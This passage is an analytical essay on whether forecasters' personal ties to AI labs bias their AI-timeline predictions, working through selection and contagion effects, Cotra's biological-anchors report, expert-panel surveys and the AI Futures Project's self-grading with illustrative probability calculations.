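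However, if employees had known about much stronger unreleased models, they should have rated present AI more highly than the public did, and they mostly didn't. A lead of a few months could produce a gap this large only if a big share of the public expected the discovery very soon after 2030. Employees might still know more about how quickly AI is improving, having watched it take over their own work month by month. When Sacher and colleagues put the answers into an economic model, the median US growth rate implied for 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for employees. But Park notes that beliefs about how much time AI saves people contributed most to this difference, and developers in METR's 2025 trial were badly wrong about how much time it saved them.

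The pattern also fits contagion, in which colleagues who talk every day and own shares in the same company could gradually raise one another's expectations. Little would correct their expectations for 2030, because they can't test them yet. They can check what AI does today by trying it, as can anyone else, which should keep the two groups' answers about the present close together.

Selection could produce the same answers without any influence at all. If employees came from the public at random except for their beliefs, people who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would have to be about 16 times as likely to end up at Anthropic as people who didn't:

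(0.91 / 0.09) / (0.39 / 0.61) ≈ 16

That is a lot, but Anthropic doesn't recruit from the public at random. If 70% of the engineers and researchers it might hire already expected such a discovery, a factor of about four would be enough, which seems quite possible given Anthropic's history. Staff answered the survey only once, so it can't show what they believed before they joined.

### Two friends with a hidden trait in common

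Following people and their friends for several years doesn't, in general, solve this problem, as Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. Homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends, is one form of selection. It causes trouble when a trait that the researcher hasn't recorded both leads people to become friends and affects what they later think or do.

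Shalizi and Thomas imagine two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian may have copied Joey. Or they may have become friends because they both liked roller coasters, and the same love of thrills may have led each of them to jump. Or they may both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was shaking apart and jumping was safer than staying.

The same thing can happen with forecasts. Suppose half of all forecasters trust trend lines and half don't, and nobody records who does. In any year, a forecaster who trusts trend lines has an 80% chance of naming a date before 2035, and one who doesn't has a 20% chance, whatever they said the year before. Friends always share this trait, and no forecaster influences another.

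Nadia and Sam are friends, and last year Nadia named a late date. If Sam named an early one, the chance of that combination was 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if they both trust trends and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if neither does. The two possibilities are therefore equally likely, and the chance that Nadia names an early date this year is 50%. If Sam also named a late date, the chance of that combination was 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if they both trust trends and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if neither does. The friends are then 16 times as likely to distrust trends as to trust them, and the chance that Nadia names an early date this year is about 24%.

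Sam had no effect on Nadia's date, but a researcher who knew only the dates would find that Nadia was twice as likely to switch to an early date if she had a friend with one. The researcher would find this even after accounting for what Nadia said last year, and adding more pairs of friends would only make the false result look more certain. The apparent effect would disappear if the researcher could also account for whether the friends trusted trends.

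Shalizi and Thomas's proof covers any case like this. Sam's earlier date is evidence about Sam's trait. Because the two are friends, it is also evidence about Nadia's trait, which affects her later date. Different amounts of influence, including none, can therefore produce the same data. Contagion may still be present, but its size can't be worked out from such data without strong assumptions or knowledge of the trait.

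Researchers had hoped to avoid the problem by studying one-sided friendships. If a forecaster names an engineer as a friend and the engineer doesn't name her back, influence should run mostly from the engineer to her. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of 400 people who had a hidden trait but didn't influence each other. Apparent influence should have been stronger in each direction about half the time, but it was stronger in the same direction in about 77% of the runs. The test can fail when people named as friends differ systematically from those who name them, as well-known lab researchers probably differ from the forecasters who follow their views.

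Contagion can also look like selection. In another of their simulations, people of two social types mostly befriended their own type. Their choices were random at first, and then they copied their friends. Type soon predicted choice, although it had no effect on what anyone chose. So if a survey found that physicists had shorter timelines than economists, that might only mean that physicists had been copying other physicists.

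Friends also tend to live through the same events, as *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) points out. Two Berkeley forecasters might shorten their timelines in the same week because they both watched the same product demonstration, not because one persuaded the other. The paper warns that measuring every relevant trait is generally impossible unless researchers control how the data are collected and can gather a great deal of data. AI forecasters are a slightly easier case than most because some of them published their reasoning years ago, in essays like Kokotajlo's that record part of what would otherwise be a hidden trait.

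### Sceptics who leave or go unheard

Selection continues after people enter the field. Someone who studies AI timelines for a year and concludes that little will happen before 2070 may well move on to another subject, and may not publish the conclusion. Suppose 100 people study the question and split evenly between early and late dates. If 40% of the early group and 10% of the late group keep publishing, readers will see 20 early forecasts and five late ones, even though opinion among the 100 is still evenly split.

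Some selection works the other way. Labs hire forecasters who expect AI soon, as happened with Karnofsky, and those forecasters are then no longer independent. Others who expect AI soon may stay away from the labs because they think it is too dangerous to help build. Kokotajlo has complained that people with short timelines often kept quiet, which would also make published forecasts too late. Some sceptics have also stayed, such as Narayanan and colleagues, who published their criticism from Princeton. It is hard to count people who have stopped publishing, but the loss of sceptics is probably the larger effect among full-time forecasters, because few people make a career of forecasting that AI is far off.

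Agreement produced by selection is weak evidence because it would exist whether or not the belief was true. Suppose 91% of a lab's employees would expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 if one was possible by then, and 85% would expect it even if it wasn't, because of who joins the lab. Hearing one randomly chosen employee say they expect it should then multiply a listener's odds by 91/85, or about 1.07, raising a 50% probability to about 52%. Asking the rest of the staff would hardly help, because nobody knows these percentages precisely enough to tell the two situations apart.

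But if people choose to work near a lab because they already expect advanced AI soon, that doesn't make their belief false. Some of them may have come to it by studying the evidence.

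## What a shared house or a marriage shows about a forecast

Open Philanthropy's (2017) page explaining its grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI discloses the best-documented personal ties between a frontier lab and people who think about AI timelines. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. They have since married, and she is now president of Anthropic.

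Open Philanthropy presented its closeness to OpenAI as a benefit. It expected to gain more from the partnership than from OpenAI's use of the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and visit about once a week for staff meetings. Both organisations were in San Francisco and their staff already had "some informal relationships", which Open Philanthropy thought would help them communicate. It also hoped that working with a leading lab would help it understand AI research better and prepare for a wide range of situations ten or more years ahead, which it found very hard to predict. A forecaster might want friends at a lab for the same reasons.

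In a 2016 blog post, Karnofsky wrote that the technical advisers he had spoken to most about AI were close friends, including Dario Amodei. He added that relying too heavily on their thinking was risky because they were fairly junior and didn't represent AI researchers in general.

Open Philanthropy included relationship disclosures in its public accounts of grants until August 2017, a few months after the OpenAI grant. It then generally stopped and removed most of the old ones from its website, explaining in its disclosure policy that some of them seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few, including the OpenAI disclosure, that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand the case for a grant.

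Open Philanthropy still collected this information internally. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* required staff who investigated grants to list relevant relatives, romantic partners, close friends and former employers, and to update the list at least once a year. The organisation's lawyers then decided whether a tie called for telling the other people approving the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or removing the investigator. According to the policy, close ties could create conflicts but also give staff "useful context and information".

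These rules mainly cover grants, hiring and purchases. Writing a timeline report doesn't award anyone money, and the policy summary doesn't mention forecasts. Readers also can't tell from the 2017 page how unusual the ties it discloses were, because an organisation that discloses its ties looks more entangled with the labs than one that doesn't.

### An argument about housemates

The house came up again in 2026, in a LessWrong argument about AI evaluators, groups such as METR that test models for dangerous abilities. The main question was what a living arrangement can show about someone's judgement, though the argument wasn't about forecasters.

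An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argued in an essay that evaluators are not independent of the labs. The adviser thought evaluators should have a different culture from the labs, few friends in common with lab staff, and no expectation of working there next. Otherwise they might share the labs' blind spots or have to justify a harsh assessment to their friends. One of the essay's examples was Christiano, the head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, who had once been a housemate of Anthropic's chief executive.

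One critic, who had lived with people they disagreed with, called this kind of reasoning guilt by association and wanted to judge evaluators by what they had done. Another pointed out that the living arrangement was nine years old and was weak evidence about Christiano's work.

The adviser replied that people who choose to live together, and who have also worked together, are more likely than others to think alike, and that one pair of housemates who disagree doesn't disprove this tendency. The adviser also argued that conduct is hard to judge because people hide things and choose what to publish, while facts about who lived with whom are harder to fake. Another participant thought the house was strong evidence that evaluators and labs belonged to one social circle.

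The two sides were partly arguing about different claims, and likelihood ratios make this easier to see. A likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing some evidence if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration, and the second row covers only evaluators already known to belong to the labs' social circle.

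| Claim about an evaluator | Chance of a past shared house if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the labs' social circle | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 50% | 95% |
| Would soften a finding to spare a lab | 12% | 8% | 1.5 | 20% | 27% |

With these numbers, the shared house nearly proves that the evaluator knows the lab's leaders socially, but it barely changes the chance that the evaluator would go easy on them. The house was relevant to the adviser's main claim, which was about structure, but the critics were right that it is weak evidence of one person's honesty or dishonesty.

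Evidence about an evaluator's conduct can outweigh the evidence from a shared house. Suppose the evaluator publishes a report that embarrasses the lab, and that 20% of evaluators who would soften findings would publish such a report, compared with 60% of those who wouldn't. The likelihood ratio is one third, and the probability that this evaluator would soften findings falls from 27% to 11%. But if the lab can decide what the evaluator publishes, the report is weaker evidence, because it might be one the lab didn't mind. If the percentages were 40% and 60% instead, the ratio would be two thirds, which would cancel the effect of the shared house and return the probability to 20%. The adviser's point about hidden conduct therefore matters most when the evidence is confidential.

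Readers can check a published forecast more easily than a confidential evaluation because they can see the reasoning. They also need to check it, because they can't tell from a shared house alone whether housemates passed on facts, influenced each other's mood, or moved in together because they already agreed.

### A forecast from the same circle

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, usually called "biological anchors", is a good test of whether close ties to a lab reliably pull forecasts towards early dates. She worked at Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to run, and she drew on advice from Christiano, who was still at OpenAI. If such ties had that effect, her forecast should have been early.

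In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a podcast interview hosted by Filan (2021), Cotra explained how the method worked. She counted AI as transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her central estimate was that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. She guessed that a transformative model would have to be about ten times as large as that implies, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones.

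She then estimated how much computing it would take to train such a model. Three of her six approaches extrapolated from existing AI models and gave totals from roughly 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. Finally, she estimated when someone could afford this, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. She put the chance at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

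These dates were close to what she believed. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she recalled that her overall view in 2020 had been roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

There is little evidence of what lab leaders expected at the time. Shane Legg of DeepMind had given 2028 as his average estimate, but that was in 2009. In an online discussion after Cotra's report, one participant remembered public comments from people at OpenAI and DeepMind that put human-level AI in roughly the second half of the 2020s, but didn't track down the originals. If that memory is right, her median was more than twenty years later than their estimates.

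Different milestones probably explain only a little of this gap. Cotra told Filan that a transformative model could be somewhat less capable than a person overall, even though faster economic growth sounds much more demanding than human-level AI. She also estimated when training such a model would become affordable, not when growth would speed up.

Cotra had considered and rejected the earlier dates proposed by other writers. Since the 1990s, they had predicted human-level AI between 2010 and 2030 because they thought computers as powerful as a brain would be cheap by then. She thought they had ignored the cost of finding the right program to run on those computers. Readers could assess this specific objection without knowing who her friends were.

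If Cotra's surroundings influenced her report, the influence may have come more from her employer than from the labs. She said that checking Karnofsky's 2016 figure, at least a 10% chance within 20 years, was loosely a focus of her work. Her estimate of 15% by 2036 is just above his minimum. She may have independently confirmed a correct figure, but it would also be unsurprising if a researcher with a very uncertain model ended up near the figure her organisation already used.

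### The input that was most wrong

Few forecasters now think 2052 is a sensible median for this. In 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that its structure had held up well. Cotra had been roughly right about how fast spending would grow and how fast chips would get cheaper. Her biggest mistake was expecting better algorithms to make training only about 30% more efficient each year, when later estimates from Epoch AI put the gain at about 200%. John Crox had put Epoch's numbers into a 2023 successor to her model and got a date of 2030.

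Cotra based the 30% mainly on a 2020 paper by two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computing needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She also relied on Christiano's summary of an older study, whose results he thought were consistent with halving every 13 to 36 months. She assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, with halving about every two and a half years, reasoning that researchers could work directly on improving performance on a narrow test but could not yet do that for transformative AI.

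A rough calculation shows how much this mattered. Alexander describes the distance from 2020's AI to the target as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹², of effective computing power, which counts both the computing and how well algorithms use it. If effective computing power grows by a constant factor g each year, the time needed is:

years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

Cotra's assumptions imply a g of about 3.6. The table changes only the rate of algorithmic progress and keeps the rest of her growth rate.

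| Source of the algorithm estimate | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth, g | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's adjusted figure | 1.3 times | 3.6 | 22 |
| The OpenAI paper, unadjusted | 1.7 times | 4.7 | 18 |
| Epoch AI's later estimate | 3 times | 8.3 | 13 |

These times are shorter than those in her full model, which didn't hold growth constant, but they show the direction of the error. Taking the OpenAI paper at face value would have brought the date forward by almost four years, though that date would still have been too late.

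This was the part of the report that a lab's enthusiasm could most easily have influenced. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input, and that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment. Much of her evidence came from people at OpenAI, but she chose to be more cautious than the OpenAI paper, which is hard to reconcile with strong influence from the lab. The paper was also public, which undermines the idea that her contacts gave her an important secret about algorithms.

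The correction didn't depend on secret information either. A reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* had heard from Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, that newer data suggested algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. By then, Cotra had moved her median to about 2040.

A commenter on Alexander's review noticed that Cotra's 2022 update made about five changes to the model, all of which shortened her timeline. If five independent corrections were equally likely to go either way, the chance that all would go the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. The original inputs may therefore have shared a bias toward later dates, as they might if Cotra had wanted to avoid a conclusion that sounded extreme. But the corrections weren't really independent, because they all followed two years of unexpectedly fast progress.

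Eliezer Yudkowsky did blame social influence, but he thought it had made the forecast too late. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) wrote that Open Philanthropy had failed at the hard problem of keeping its timelines free of "what plays well with our funders and friends". He thought the whole biological method was absurd, not just one of its inputs.

His charge is difficult to test. He inferred the influence largely from the organisation's behaviour, including a prize contest for criticisms of its views. He said all the prize money went to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk. Others replied that the wider world had underestimated AI by far more. One of them noted that Cotra had been much closer than a panel of superforecasters on how much companies would spend on training. People without her friends and funders predicted even later dates than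 she did, which is odd if those ties had pulled her towards late dates.

### Short timelines that stayed private

Several replies suggest that people around Open Philanthropy privately had shorter timelines than those in its best-known report, by Cotra. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, had the impression that this was generally true. He told Yudkowsky that a couple of leading machine-learning researchers concerned with safety had argued in 2017 for timelines of five years, and that many others, including close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy, expected 10 to 20 years.

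Their views may have been less visible partly because some of them insisted on secrecy. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers on AI. The speakers took short timelines seriously but wanted to keep this quiet, because they feared others would conclude that AI was worth building without also concluding that it was dangerous. Another participant said the organisation's advisers had since earned unusually large returns by betting that AI would progress faster than markets expected.

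These are recollections from 2025, after fast progress had made short timelines look sensible, and people may remember the successful predictions best. Some of the private views were also wrong. The researchers who gave five years in 2017 expected advanced AI around 2022, and a forecaster who copied them would have predicted it much too early.

Still, if the recollections are roughly right, Cotra's circle held useful opinions that her published median didn't reflect. These seem to have been mostly judgements about where AI was heading, not secrets. A month before she finished writing, OpenAI had released GPT-3, the strongest sign yet that bigger models would keep improving. Her contacts could have added their confidence that the trend would continue. A cautious forecaster discounts that kind of confidence because she can't check it, but in this case doing so made the forecast worse.

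The report can't show what Cotra would have written without these contacts. She might have chosen 2070, in which case talking to people at OpenAI would have shortened her timeline by twenty years, even though it still looked long. But the case does show that a forecaster from a lab's social circle won't always repeat the lab's dates.

### Equally connected forecasters who disagree

People with similar contacts can reach very different dates even when they use the same model. Kokotajlo recalled in the same 2025 discussion that he had changed the inputs he thought were wrong in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the method could produce either 2030 or 2050, people were probably starting with an intuition and then looking for inputs to match. Kokotajlo accepted that this is common, but thought that working with the model had changed his own intuitions.

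Both could be partly right. If intuitions drive the inputs, a detailed model protects a forecast from social influence less than it appears to. But the model showed that Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed mainly about how much computation transformative AI would need, which they could not have discovered by comparing only their forecast dates.

The disagreement was wider when the two debated timelines with Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, in November 2023. Each gave a median estimate of when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo said four years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. Kokotajlo, who gave the earliest date, was then working at OpenAI, so he wasn't an independent forecaster. But Cotra and Erdil both belonged to organisations with close links to labs, and their medians were 27 years apart. AI has since advanced much faster than in Erdil's median scenario.

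Erdil later left Epoch, as did his colleagues Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu. All three were at Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all human labour, by the time they published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to critics who said their work would destroy the world. Such a company has an obvious reason to promote early dates. Yet a month later Barnett told Yudkowsky that his median for transformative AI, under Cotra's definition, was about 2045, and that 2050 was still reasonable. He was taking the definition literally, as a tenfold increase in economic growth, so he may expect very capable AI much sooner.

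Connected forecasters also reject the labs' own predictions. Anthropic has said it expects powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* put the chance of this at about 6%, and thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, for their help. It also argued that society was badly underprepared for powerful AI, so the low estimate did not come from a general wish to play AI down.

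Connected forecasters disagree, so their contacts don't fully determine their forecasts, but those contacts could still shift all the forecasts in the same direction. If talking to lab employees had shortened each of the three medians from 2023 by five years, the medians would otherwise have been nine, 18 and 45 years, with the same gaps between them.

The disagreement also makes a shift of that size very hard to detect. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord ran an exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which eight people, including Ord, drew their probability distributions for when human-level AI would arrive, without seeing one another's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Five of them fall between 2032 and 2035, which could reflect shared reasoning or years of conversation, but the standard deviation of all eight is about 18 years. If connected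 and unconnected forecasters each varied that much, it would take about 100 people in each group for a five-year difference between the groups' averages to reach twice its standard error.

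## Whose forecasts of recent AI progress were most accurate

Connected forecasters disagree too widely about distant dates for those forecasts to show whether friends at the labs help or mislead them. But some of their shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. If those friends pass on useful private information, connected forecasters should have been more accurate than other people.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had expected far too little progress, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, though by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd thought that if they said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to 18 months.

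Todd's reputation stands to benefit from a finding that AI beat nearly everyone's expectations. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that Coefficient Giving has funded heavily, and in March 2025 he argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by that year. Many people accused him of believing the hype. One reader objected that the article opened with the opinions of company heads, who have strong motives to name early dates. However, Todd also reports that his own forecasts were too slow.

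| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

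Todd's forecasts for the two tests were too low, but most people's were even lower. He thinks one cause was treating scores as if they rose in a straight line, when going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. He may have been too optimistic only about revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion across the frontier companies by the end of 2026.

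### The expert panel

Todd made his formal forecasts as a member of a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI industry leaders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* says the project will run for three years, long enough to score many of the answers.

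The panel's headline results pool all the experts, so they can't show whether people at AI companies forecast more accurately than academics. Even a breakdown by employer wouldn't identify people who have friends at a lab but work elsewhere.

Todd's ranking of the groups doesn't hold on every question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did and nine years earlier than the public did.

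The same panel gave distant dates for AGI, which the institute defined as an AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if they do. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

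The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition people often leave out when they quote it. The experts put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40% (0.8 × 50%). Under the same condition, they gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, or 60% overall. Their unconditional median is therefore around 2057, although this is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

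The wording may also push the date later, because panellists could take time to agree that AGI exists. The institute revised its account of an earlier question after online critics objected. That question had also asked panellists to predict what the panel would conclude.

### Thirty years early in mathematics

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came about 28 years before the researchers' median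 date. Hundreds of further results from OpenAI followed within weeks.

A median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026, and many of the researchers may have given that year a small chance. But even Todd, who expected faster progress than most people, gave it only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, was one of the few to predict such results. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

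A lack of private information doesn't explain the researchers' error very well, because nobody at a lab in December 2024 could have told them about a result almost two years away. Lab staff might have known which methods looked promising, but the most accurate forecasters could also have trusted the public trend more than their colleagues did.

### A crowd with short timelines

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a very different group. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through its newsletter and X. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

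| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

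They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, while Todd later forecast a lower score for a date a year after theirs. Their success suggests that optimistic people could forecast test scores fairly well from public trends. However, some of the 421 forecasters may have had friends at labs, and the published results don't separate them from the rest.

Within this group, people who expected AI sooner did not score better. People who expected those machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the five tests, and people who expected them later averaged +0.059. Leaderboard scores ran from about −6 to 2, and a gap this small could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

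The survey also gives some idea of how much a tip from a friend could have improved a forecast. It opened before OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Someone who heard the score early from a friend at OpenAI could have avoided most of the initial underestimate, but that advantage would have lasted only weeks.

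### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

Among forecasters with ties to labs, the AI Futures Project has the best-documented record. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) listed experience at OpenAI among their sources, along with trends, war games and expert feedback. They later added a note explaining that 2027 was the year they thought most likely for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander put the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Progress a little slower than the scenario would therefore match their expectations.

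In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were far behind. The project had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

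The 65% depends on how the authors combined their predictions. They averaged across categories, but averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. They rejected that method because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. One category, the speed-up that AI gives to research software, scored 17%. Replying to criticism at the newsletter Second Thoughts, one author said the low score was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start, not because it had grown slowly since.

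By August they put the pace at 70–90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the two grades aren't fully comparable, because they had removed some old predictions, including the ones about mid-2025 test scores, which had turned out badly. They also acknowledged two misses. The scenario had China merging its AI projects and prioritizing computing power by mid-2026, which had not happened, and one survey showed no rise in public attention to AI.

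Their forecasts moved a good deal more than their grades did. All the dates in this table are medians for the Automated Coder.

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August medians come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the date his simple uplift formula gave, because he combined three methods in a fuller model.

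Both men had lengthened their timelines during 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had adapted the *AI 2027* models and expected slower progress, noted that the authors moved towards its position that year and quickly moved back in early 2026. Public evidence explains these changes better than the influence of friends at the labs, since results on coding tests were disappointing in 2025 and then improved quickly. If such friends simply led forecasters to predict early dates, the longer timelines in 2025 would be hard to explain.

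Lab contacts contributed somewhat to the change in April. The AI Futures Project wrote that some company researchers its staff respected kept predicting automated AI research even sooner than its staff did, "both in public and in private discussions". It gave this a little weight, noting that many other researchers had longer timelines. It is unclear whether the staff were responding to private information or just being swayed by the researchers' opinions, but the project listed this reason last, after several changes to published measurements.

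### A surprise from inside Anthropic

The largest recent revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by evaluators with access to Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by a multiple anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

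Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That figure is consistent with treating the 80% as a share of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74), and it put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. All of them now expected an AI that could replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them, had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

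This was unlikely under their August models. Even Kokotajlo's gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. If METR is right, forecasters with many contacts at the labs had badly underestimated a speed-up that Anthropic's own staff were in a position to notice.

Greenblatt's private estimate, which Kokotajlo had used, was also 1.7, but for the productivity of research staff. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.3, and speeding it up by a factor of 1.7 would require staff to be about 2.6 times as productive. The pace may have risen since Greenblatt made his estimate, but in this case the information from a personal contact pointed to slower progress than METR later found.

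METR's estimate is uncertain. At the bottom of its range, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2 (1.3^0.8), which would have surprised few people. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. So Lifland and his colleagues moved their dates a long way based on a conclusion whose evidence they could only partly inspect. They were open about this, and because METR had published its conclusion, people without ties to Anthropic could have made the same revision that week.

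### Other people close to the labs

Individual records are mixed. Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025. On 14 January 2026 she published forecasts for that year. By 5 March, when she was working at METR, she had written in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her predictions for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

An Epoch AI researcher, by contrast, overestimated progress on FrontierMath, a test that Epoch AI built. In May 2025 he expected scores to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year. He missed by about ten points despite knowing the test from the inside, while the median forecaster was almost exactly right. In Epoch AI's review, he admitted that he had probably read too much into o3.

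A forecaster at Redwood Research moved towards longer timelines during 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gave the lack of unusually fast progress that year as a reason. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later described a large error in the other direction. The forecast had been that AI could handle tasks about four times as long as METR's when the results were easy and inexpensive to check, but the figure seemed to be about 20 times.

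Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, overestimated AI revenue. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* sketched revenue of about $100 billion a year, but a two-year scorecard of the same name found that the most generous estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. His prediction that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 was still open.

Sceptics of AI hype have also made inaccurate forecasts. Jessica Taylor, who warned in 2019 that pressures were making timelines too short, guessed in 2023 that AI in 2025 would still fail at a certain word puzzle or a similar task that people find easy. She marked this guess as false in *2025 in AI predictions* and wrote that she had underestimated language models, especially those trained to reason.

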